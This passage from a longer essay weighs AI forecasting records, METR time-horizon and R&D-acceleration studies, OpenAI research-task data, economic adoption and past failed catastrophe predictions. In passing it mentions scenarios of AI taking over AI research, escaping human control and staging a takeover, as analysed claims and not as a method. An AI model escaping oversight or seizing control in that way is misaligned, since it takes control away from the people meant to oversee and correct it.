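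Sarma and colleagues take Steinhardt's results to show that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. But he based his low opinion of the researchers in the first year on hallway conversations. In the second year, they made formal forecasts for small prizes, so they may have done better only because they thought harder.

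The other tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. It had 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They made forecasts alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Three years later, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

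| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Progress surprised both the experts and the superforecasters, but it surprised the superforecasters more. The experts had given the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters had, so a reader who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress would now give the experts' view about 79%. Multiplying the likelihood ratios for all four outcomes would give about 65 to 1, or more than 98%, but this would count the same surprise four times,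 because all four outcomes resulted from better language models.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Someone who was optimistic about every technology would have done well on the AI questions despite being wrong about hydrogen.

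Individual participants also did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median didn't clearly beat extrapolating the trend.

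The institute's newer panel of experts and superforecasters also predicted when AI will beat the superforecasters' score on a forecasting benchmark called ForecastBench. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected slower progress than the experts, but on this question they expected faster progress. Their median date for AGI is also slightly earlier than the experts'.

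All three dates may still be too late. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems appear level with the superforecasters, and that one ranks above their median on questions from prediction markets. Good Judgment, which has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems keep improving and answer new questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that gets less reliable every month. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether superforecasters would win a new contest.

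### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the 2022 tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The superforecasters' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%. For extinction, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The figures that The Irish Times reported for both groups together are therefore the superforecasters' alone, and omit the experts' higher estimates.

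The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, or one in ten thousand, and the chance of extinction by then at one in a million. The follow-up study doesn't support rejecting these estimates because the same people gave an Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, or accepting them because superforecasters have good records in politics and economics. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the short-term questions that had resolved with their estimates of risk over the rest of the century, and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant.

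The organisers tried another way to identify good long-range forecasters. They couldn't pay anyone for being right about 2100, so they asked participants to predict one another's answers and rewarded those who did this best. The winners tended to give lower estimates of risk. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

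There are reasons to doubt both groups. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, said he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning in his part of the tournament. Many of the superforecasters he met suspected the recent progress was hype, and with 59 questions to discuss, he couldn't get them to look closely at why he disagreed. The experts were hardly a neutral sample. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

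Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of argument changed few participants' minds. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. The researchers suggest that people look for evidence to confirm what they already believe when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. The pattern could also arise if these participants think the danger begins with AGI and that AGI is decades away. But that would not so easily explain why they also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

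Unless extinction happens, time won't settle the argument about how likely it is. The experts gave people a 97% chance of still being here in 2100, and the superforecasters gave 99.62%. If people are still here then, a reader who started out evenly split between the two forecasts would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' forecast.

### The proponents' best records

Williams thinks the proponents seem to have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics. His best example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It described a boom in chatbots and AI assistants, and Williams says it has held up surprisingly well. AI sometimes progressed faster than Kokotajlo predicted. He expected it to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already beating most human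 players in an online league in 2022. Some of his predictions about society were also wrong, such as that propaganda and censorship would split the internet into separate ideological territories by about now.

The scenario is impressive, but it became famous because it proved accurate. Many people speculated about AI in 2021, and nobody has graded all their predictions. Critics who judge the field by Simon's worst prediction make the same mistake as proponents who judge it by Kokotajlo's best one. Kokotajlo's later work is a better test because thousands of people were following it before the results came in.

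*AI 2027*, which he and four co-authors published in April 2025, predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred. It predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by the middle of 2025. The best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. When the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in early 2026, it judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, though most of the descriptive predictions were on track. At that pace, the "superhuman coder" that the scenario predicts for March 2027 would arrive about a year late. That delay is small compared with Simon's, but the first year was the easy part to forecast. The scenario's most important claims, about AI taking over AI research and then escaping human control, concern 2027 and later.

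Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 have instead been too low, at least on software. In January, her median forecast for the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that AI completes half the time) was 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) guessed that it would be more than 100 hours. A model released in February had reached about 12 hours, and she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. The 12-hour estimate was itself very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

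She also chose ten tasks, and gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. In August she scored them in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks, playing a Pokémon game as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem in the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably managed a third, making a simple story game from a one-paragraph prompt. She wasn't sure whether it could organise a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably managed only one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and it was nowhere near being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

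Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but the tally alone doesn't show this. If her probabilities were right, AI should manage about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By mid-August it had managed three of the easier tasks and perhaps one of the harder ones, which is roughly on schedule. She relied heavily on two AI models to do the scoring. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

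### From benchmarks to revenue and deaths

Skill at forecasting test scores matters to the argument about catastrophe only if it carries over to other questions. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it was generally intelligent, and Deep Blue proved him wrong. A proponent who forecasts a test score correctly can make the same kind of mistake about what the score means.

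In the 2025 survey that Epoch AI examined, the same people forecast both benchmark results and effects on the world, so the two kinds of forecast can be compared directly. The 421 respondents leaned towards the proponents' view. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave a chance of more than 10% that this would lead to something like extinction. Their median benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate. They predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They were furthest off on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they predicted 62% and the result was 82%.

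They did worse on revenue and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third overall, predicted about $17 billion. The survey had given everyone an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even someone who started from the correct $6.4 billion and expected it to triple would have predicted only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

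Even a group of enthusiasts underestimated how much customers would pay for AI, which is awkward for sceptics who say that it impresses people in tests but disappoints them at work. But the revenue doesn't show that AI had made those customers more productive, because some of it comes from companies that are experimenting and from people who enjoy talking to a chatbot.

One set of questions was more relevant to catastrophe. The respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that a model could meaningfully help people with little training. However, they were forecasting how a company would rate its own product, and a company may choose the higher rating as a precaution. The result is some evidence that people underestimate how fast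 dangerous abilities develop, but not that those abilities will kill anyone.

No one has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. Records of forecasting benchmark results can help a reader choose between forecasts of timing, but they are little help in judging whether AGI would cause mass death.

Better timing forecasts would still change the overall estimate. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AGI by 2030 a 1% chance and an AI catastrophe by then a 0.01% chance. Assuming a catastrophe requires AGI, those figures imply a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if AGI arrives by then. If the chance of AGI by 2030 were instead 30%, the risk of catastrophe would rise thirtyfold, to 0.3%. This is a rough guide, because it combines medians from separate questions and because AGI that arrives early would leave less time to make it safe. But 0.3% is still far below the 10%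 that Christiano gives for a takeover within a single year. To accept a figure that high, a reader would have to think that the superforecasters were also wrong about how AGI would behave and what it could do to people, and their poor forecasts of mathematics scores are not much evidence of that.

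## Do current measurements point to AGI within a few years?

By November 2026, proponents were relying less on surveys of experts than on measurements of what AI systems can do. The two most influential, both from METR, are a chart of how long a task AI can complete and an estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Both show rapid progress on tasks that a computer can mark. Concluding from this that AGI will arrive within a few years requires several more assumptions, and figures that OpenAI published the same month cast doubt on some of them.

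### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon, the measure that Cotra forecast for 2026, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The calculation has three steps, as Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. METR first records how long skilled people take over each task. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that METR hired programmers and timed them. The easiest tasks, such as a question about a programming language's syntax, take them a few seconds, and the hardest take many hours. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its results, because models usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. Finally, it reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has this form:

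> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^b)

For a task as long as the horizon, this gives 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. The number b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the curve crossed 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes but 80% at 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That makes b about 0.58 and puts the 90% point at about 7 minutes. With a "five-hour horizon", about half of the five-hour jobs given to the model would come back unfinished or wrong.

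The human times are a weak part of the calculation. METR averages the successful attempts at each task and treats the result as exact, although it had few attempts at some tasks and nobody finished others. Cotra points out that METR more often had to guess the times for the longest tasks, which are the ones that matter for the newest models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

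The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense, because an error that makes every horizon twice as long moves the whole line up without changing its slope. The reanalysis couldn't check whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, which could distort the slope too. Still, the estimate of the trend's speed is more reliable than the estimate of any single model's horizon.

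Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects more to the tasks themselves. METR admits that they differ from real work: a computer scores them, no other agents take part, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the chart is almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, since a model that can finish a day's programming is clearly more useful than one that can manage only a few minutes' worth. But he is right that a trend on these tasks may not hold for others.

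### Tasks without an answer key

On METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled about every four months. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported that by May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure.

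METR's 20 November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), uses much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models are weaker where a task needs judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

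The likely reason is how companies train these systems. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer in seconds, but badly for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much.

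Judgement is improving too. METR rated the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Proponents can reasonably argue that judgement is only a year or two behind programming, but two grades on a rough scale don't give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The best-measured abilities are also the ones that companies find easiest to train, so a forecast of AGI from the chart depends on the other abilities keeping up.

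### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR also tried to measure how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They saw the scores of unreleased models, reviewed data on computing power and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. On 5 November they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

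Their main evidence was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's overall judgement that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3, and that it applies to "well-specified tasks".

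METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration but calls this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the guess is right, Anthropic without AI would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR also thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

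Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices in the analysis, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, prefers the simpler explanation that Anthropic began behind the leading companies and sped up by catching up with them. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that Anthropic wasn't scaling up its training compute faster than before, but money also buys staff, data and experiments, so both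 findings could be true.

Part of the gain may have been a single jump. Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it was about five times as large. A larger model brings forward progress that would have come later, and a company can't repeat a fivefold increase every few months. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data quite well. METR's own analysis rules out a jump with no acceleration afterwards. Most of these readings leave some acceleration, but a lasting rate of 1.4 or 1.6 is a much weaker basis for predicting an explosion than 1.9.

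Anthropic's staff gave far higher figures. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR gave these answers very little weight. In a review published in May, it had been equally critical of a staff survey that pointed the other way, which Anthropic had cited as evidence of low risk. METR (2026) said that survey was too small and poorly framed to show much.

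Few outsiders can check any of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. thezvi infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers were unsure how to combine them. METR's reputation for careful work gives readers who can't see the evidence a reason to take its judgment seriously, but they have less reason to be persuaded than the people who saw it.

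The public had already seen one case in which Anthropic's private figures were less reassuring than its published ones. In a document published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

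### Research tasks at OpenAI

METR's index is made of benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring real work, because it uses tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to AI agents. It estimates that between March and October, the share of tasks the agents finished without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

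Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks in monitoring a training run, 35% in launching one, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the agents still have trouble with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

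From data like these, Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart imply 80% horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam accepts that some gap was to be expected, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. But even divided by ten, the extrapolated horizons are three or four times as long as the ones he calculates. He adds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than the charts predict.

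Naam's 16-minute figure includes an adjustment in AI's favour. He didn't want to count failures against the model when the task was ambiguous or impossible, or when the agent's tools broke. He says the uncertainty about this correction doesn't change any of his conclusions much.

OpenAI's published figures allow a rough test. We can take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of its two ranges and draw a curve like METR's through the two success rates for each month. We can then assume that some fixed share of the tasks was impossible and calculate the success rate on the rest.

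| Share of tasks that were impossible | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| One in ten | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 9 months |
| One in five | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The exact values are unreliable because they are extrapolated from two points on tasks lasting hours to tasks lasting minutes. Naam used more data and got 16 minutes after adjustment, so the real horizons are probably shorter than those in the table. But the table still shows how much the correction matters. If one task in five is impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 80% of the time, so an 80% threshold partly measures how well people write their requests.

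Naam's conclusion about the level of AI's abilities still holds, because an 80% horizon of 44 minutes is far short of the nearly nine hours that the extrapolations imply, though the remaining gap would be little more than the tenfold difference METR expected. His conclusion about the rate of growth is less certain, because a modest change in the share of impossible tasks cuts the doubling time from 19 months to 6.

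The rate also depends on the threshold. On the same curves, without correction, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months. That is not much slower than the four months on METR's chart. The true rate may be higher if researchers give the agents harder tasks as they improve, since that would hold the success rate down. OpenAI's data therefore support Naam's claim that AI is much less capable at real work than the charts suggest, but they don't show that it is improving slowly.

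### From a trend line to AGI

Suppose AGI arrives when models can complete tasks that take a person a working year, or about 2,000 hours. A 16-hour horizon would have to double seven times to reach that length. At four months per doubling, that would take 28 months, from the spring of 2026 to the summer of 2028.

The same calculation gives different dates when it uses other measurements. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks doubles every five months, it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030. The 80% horizon on those tasks would reach 2,000 hours in about 2046 if every task was possible, and in 2032 if one in five wasn't. All these dates are extrapolated from the same few months of progress. Even if growth is exponential, the forecast depends on which measurement is used, and that choice accounts for most of the gap between the proponents' forecasts and those of the Forecasting Research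 Institute's experts.

Even the earliest date requires assumptions that the measurements don't test. One is that success on automatically scored tasks carries over to the rest of cognitive work. AGI has to match people at nearly all of it, including management, teaching and deciding which problems are worth solving. If AI's judgement improves at the same rate as its performance on scored tasks but two years behind, the projected date moves from the summer of 2028 to the summer of 2030. If judgement improves only when people find a way to score it, the chart can't be used to project a date.

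The calculation also leaves out reliability. A model that gets each stage of a ten-stage project right 80% of the time, and never notices its errors, will finish the project correctly about 11% of the time. People also make mistakes at every stage, but they usually catch many of them. How much this matters depends on the work. A mathematician can let a model fail nine times and keep the tenth proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding it, but a company can't let a model get its payroll wrong nine times out of ten. Research includes both kinds of work, which may be why OpenAI's agents do so much better at watching a training run than at launching one.

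**Strong feedback** could bring the date forward. In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. Anthropic now makes about two years' worth of progress, at its old pace, every 12 months. Call that one step. If each step doubles the pace, the next takes 12 months, then 6, then 3, and an unlimited number of steps fits into two years. If each step raises the pace by only 10%, Anthropic will make a little over four years' worth of progress in those two years, which would be remarkable but not an explosion. METR's figure of 1.9 is compatible with both cases because it measures the pace, not how the pace responds to better AI. This is the main gap in the argument for an intelligence explosion in 2027.

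There is some evidence about the response, and most of it is discouraging for proponents. If AI made half of a company's research go 12 times as fast but did not speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half became infinitely fast, the whole would go only twice as fast. The staff's claim of twelvefold productivity and METR's estimate of 1.9 fit this explanation well, though the poll is too weak to prove it. AI may also learn to speed up the second half.

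METR has also tested the feedback directly on a small scale. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2, and METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost them about $2,500 in labour. METR then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on the same problem. Two older models made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. At budgets above $3,300, people were better value than any of the models. Although these models were not the newest by November and the volunteers had already found the easy improvements, a system close to taking over AI research should be able to do more than this.

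McCandlish's summary of the Anthropic study fits these results. He says METR concluded that AI cannot yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. Anthropic's researchers mostly use it as an assistant, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data on who leads its research and predicts near-full automation by the end of 2027. thezvi is more cautious and puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He worries that other people have begun to expect superintelligence that year.

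The last assumption is that **compute** will keep growing. METR found that training compute didn't accelerate, but progress may still need more of it, because the older trend also depended on companies using more computing power each year. That requires chips, electricity and investors. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident and changed its mind several times during the study. Most of the extrapolations above also need much longer than 12 months.

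Some of these assumptions can be checked soon. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's tasks keeps doubling every five months, its agents should complete about 60% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October 2027. If the doubling time lengthens to ten months, they should complete a little under half of them. A completion rate well above 60% would suggest that the feedback is strong.

### The argument from the economy

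Many sceptics ignore the benchmarks and look at the economy instead. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because companies have to reorganise their work around a new technology before they get much out of it. Hanania sides with them in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. He says that people in this camp look at market indicators, while those who expect limitless prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry.

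At the end of 2025, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was still only about a tenth of 1% of the American economy. Faster, Please! argued in May 2026 that even a record time horizon wouldn't by itself persuade companies to let AI work unsupervised. If AI could already do what a skilled programmer does in 16 hours, one might expect employers to be keener to let it.

Adoption may be slow because the technology isn't good enough, or because companies are slow to use technology that is. A bank has regulators, old software and staff who don't want to change, so its slow adoption is weak evidence of what AI can do. OpenAI has few of these obstacles. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, up 62% in a month. That would be about $600,000 over a working year. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the agents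 for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount.

This is still strong evidence that AI is useful to people who are free to use it, although these users work for the company that makes it and don't pay for it. It suggests that slow organisations cause part of the delay elsewhere, as both sides believe. But OpenAI still needs its researchers. Agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks even though nobody was reluctant to use them, so slow adoption can't fully explain AI's modest effect on the economy. TechRadar also notes that OpenAI's measures of research activity have risen but don't show that science is moving faster.

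Proponents have a good reply about timing. In their scenario, AI companies automate their own research first, which they can do before anything changes in the rest of the economy. Revenue, which Todd calls his favourite benchmark, is also growing quickly. The three companies' total rose almost fivefold in 2025. If it then quadrupled every year, it would be only about 0.4% of the American economy at the end of 2026 but more than 6% two years later, so the industry's size in 2026 would not be enough to distinguish this path from an ordinary boom. However, extending the revenue line, like extending METR's, assumes that the trend will continue, and customers may run out of uses for AI, or money to pay for it, well before 2028.

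Modest economic effects should therefore lower a reader's estimate a little. Suppose the chance of seeing only effects this small by now is 95% if AGI is more than five years away, and 80% if it is closer. A reader who gave AGI within five years a 30% chance should lower that to about 27%. The argument will get stronger if the effects stay small. If AI agents could do most office work by the end of 2028 and companies were free to use them, many companies would already be doing so, and another year of modest revenue would then be much harder to reconcile with AGI being close.

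## Which past predictions of catastrophe failed, and why?

Many people dismiss warnings about AI without looking at benchmarks or revenue, because so many earlier predictions of disaster failed. The economist Jeffrey Miron, in *Will AI Destroy the World?*, makes this argument. He cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years, answers "We have heard this before", and gives six examples. But four of the six aren't warnings of harm. Ken Olsen, who ran a computer company, saw no reason for anyone to have a computer at home. The astronomer Clifford Stoll thought online shopping would never work, the economist Paul Krugman expected the internet to matter no more than the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer of Microsoft gave the iPhone no chance of a significant market share. All four underestimated a new technology, so they resemble AI sceptics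 more than AI proponents.

The fifth example is the 1960s fear that automation would cause mass unemployment. The sixth is a 1946 warning by Albert Einstein's Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists that nuclear weapons would "surely destroy our civilization". Miron doesn't mention that the committee said this would happen if war broke out, presumably between great powers. No such war has happened, so nobody knows whether the committee was right.

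A predicted catastrophe may not have happened because the theory behind the prediction was wrong, because people removed the danger, or because not enough time has passed. There are clear cases of each.

### Famines and oil fires

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever emergency programmes governments began. Famines in that decade killed a few million people, in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia among other places. The world's population has more than doubled since he wrote, and food production has grown faster. Ehrlich assumed harvests couldn't keep up with population, but farmers in India and Pakistan were then starting to plant high-yielding wheat bred by the agronomist Norman Borlaug. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 to 20 million tonnes between 1965 and 1970.

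Ehrlich had ruled out in advance that any effort like the one to breed and distribute the new wheat would work, so its success counts against his theory. That holds even if, as his defenders can say, this enormous effort averted a disaster. The theory could also have done harm. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock urged the United States to stop sending food to countries that they thought it couldn't save, including India and Egypt. If Washington had taken their advice, people might have starved because of a false warning.

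The forecasts about Kuwait's oil wells failed within months. In January 1991, as Iraq threatened to burn the wells, the astronomer Carl Sagan and several atmospheric scientists warned that sunlight would heat the black smoke and lift it into the stratosphere, where it could stay long enough to cool Asia and ruin harvests. Sagan compared the possible effects to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused a "year without a summer". Iraqi troops then set fire to more than 600 wells. Under the smoke, noon was as dark as night and temperatures around the Gulf fell by several degrees. But the smoke stayed in the lowest six kilometres or so of the atmosphere, where rain soon washed it out, and Asia's harvests survived. The physicist Fred Singer, who had debated Sagan on television, predicted that the smoke would stay lower than it did, but his forecast was much more accurate than Sagan's.

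Firefighters put out the last well in November 1991, sooner than many people expected. But the smoke hadn't reached the stratosphere even when the fires were at their worst, so their early end doesn't explain why the forecast failed. Sagan later listed the forecast among his own mistakes.

### The ozone layer and the year 2000

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Estimates of the loss rose and fell for a decade, and by 1984 the US National Academy of Sciences had cut its figure to between 2% and 4%. The next year, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. The models behind the estimates had left out chemical reactions on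 the surfaces of polar clouds, so the warnings had understated the damage where it was worst.

The ozone scare was a real danger that governments acted to prevent, so the survival of the ozone layer doesn't make it a false alarm. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and went on to phase out almost all production of CFCs. NASA scientists later simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. A simulation can be wrong, but there is also direct evidence that the treaty worked. The amount of CFCs in the air stopped rising and began to fall, and ozone has started to recover as the theory predicts.

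The year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Edward Yardeni, the chief economist of Deutsche Bank's American securities business, gave a 70% chance that this would cause a severe global recession in 2000. Survivalists predicted the collapse of power grids and banks. Companies and governments spent between $300 billion and $600 billion finding and fixing the faults, according to the consultancy Gartner. New Year's Day passed with only minor failures.

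Programmers who did Y2K repairs are sure that their work prevented serious trouble. They found real faults, and one they missed did harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated pregnant women's ages after the date change, so more than 150 of them were given the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries that spent little and started late, such as Italy and Russia, came through about as well as those that spent heavily, as did many small businesses that did almost nothing. The programmers reply that these countries relied less on computers and benefited from software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired.

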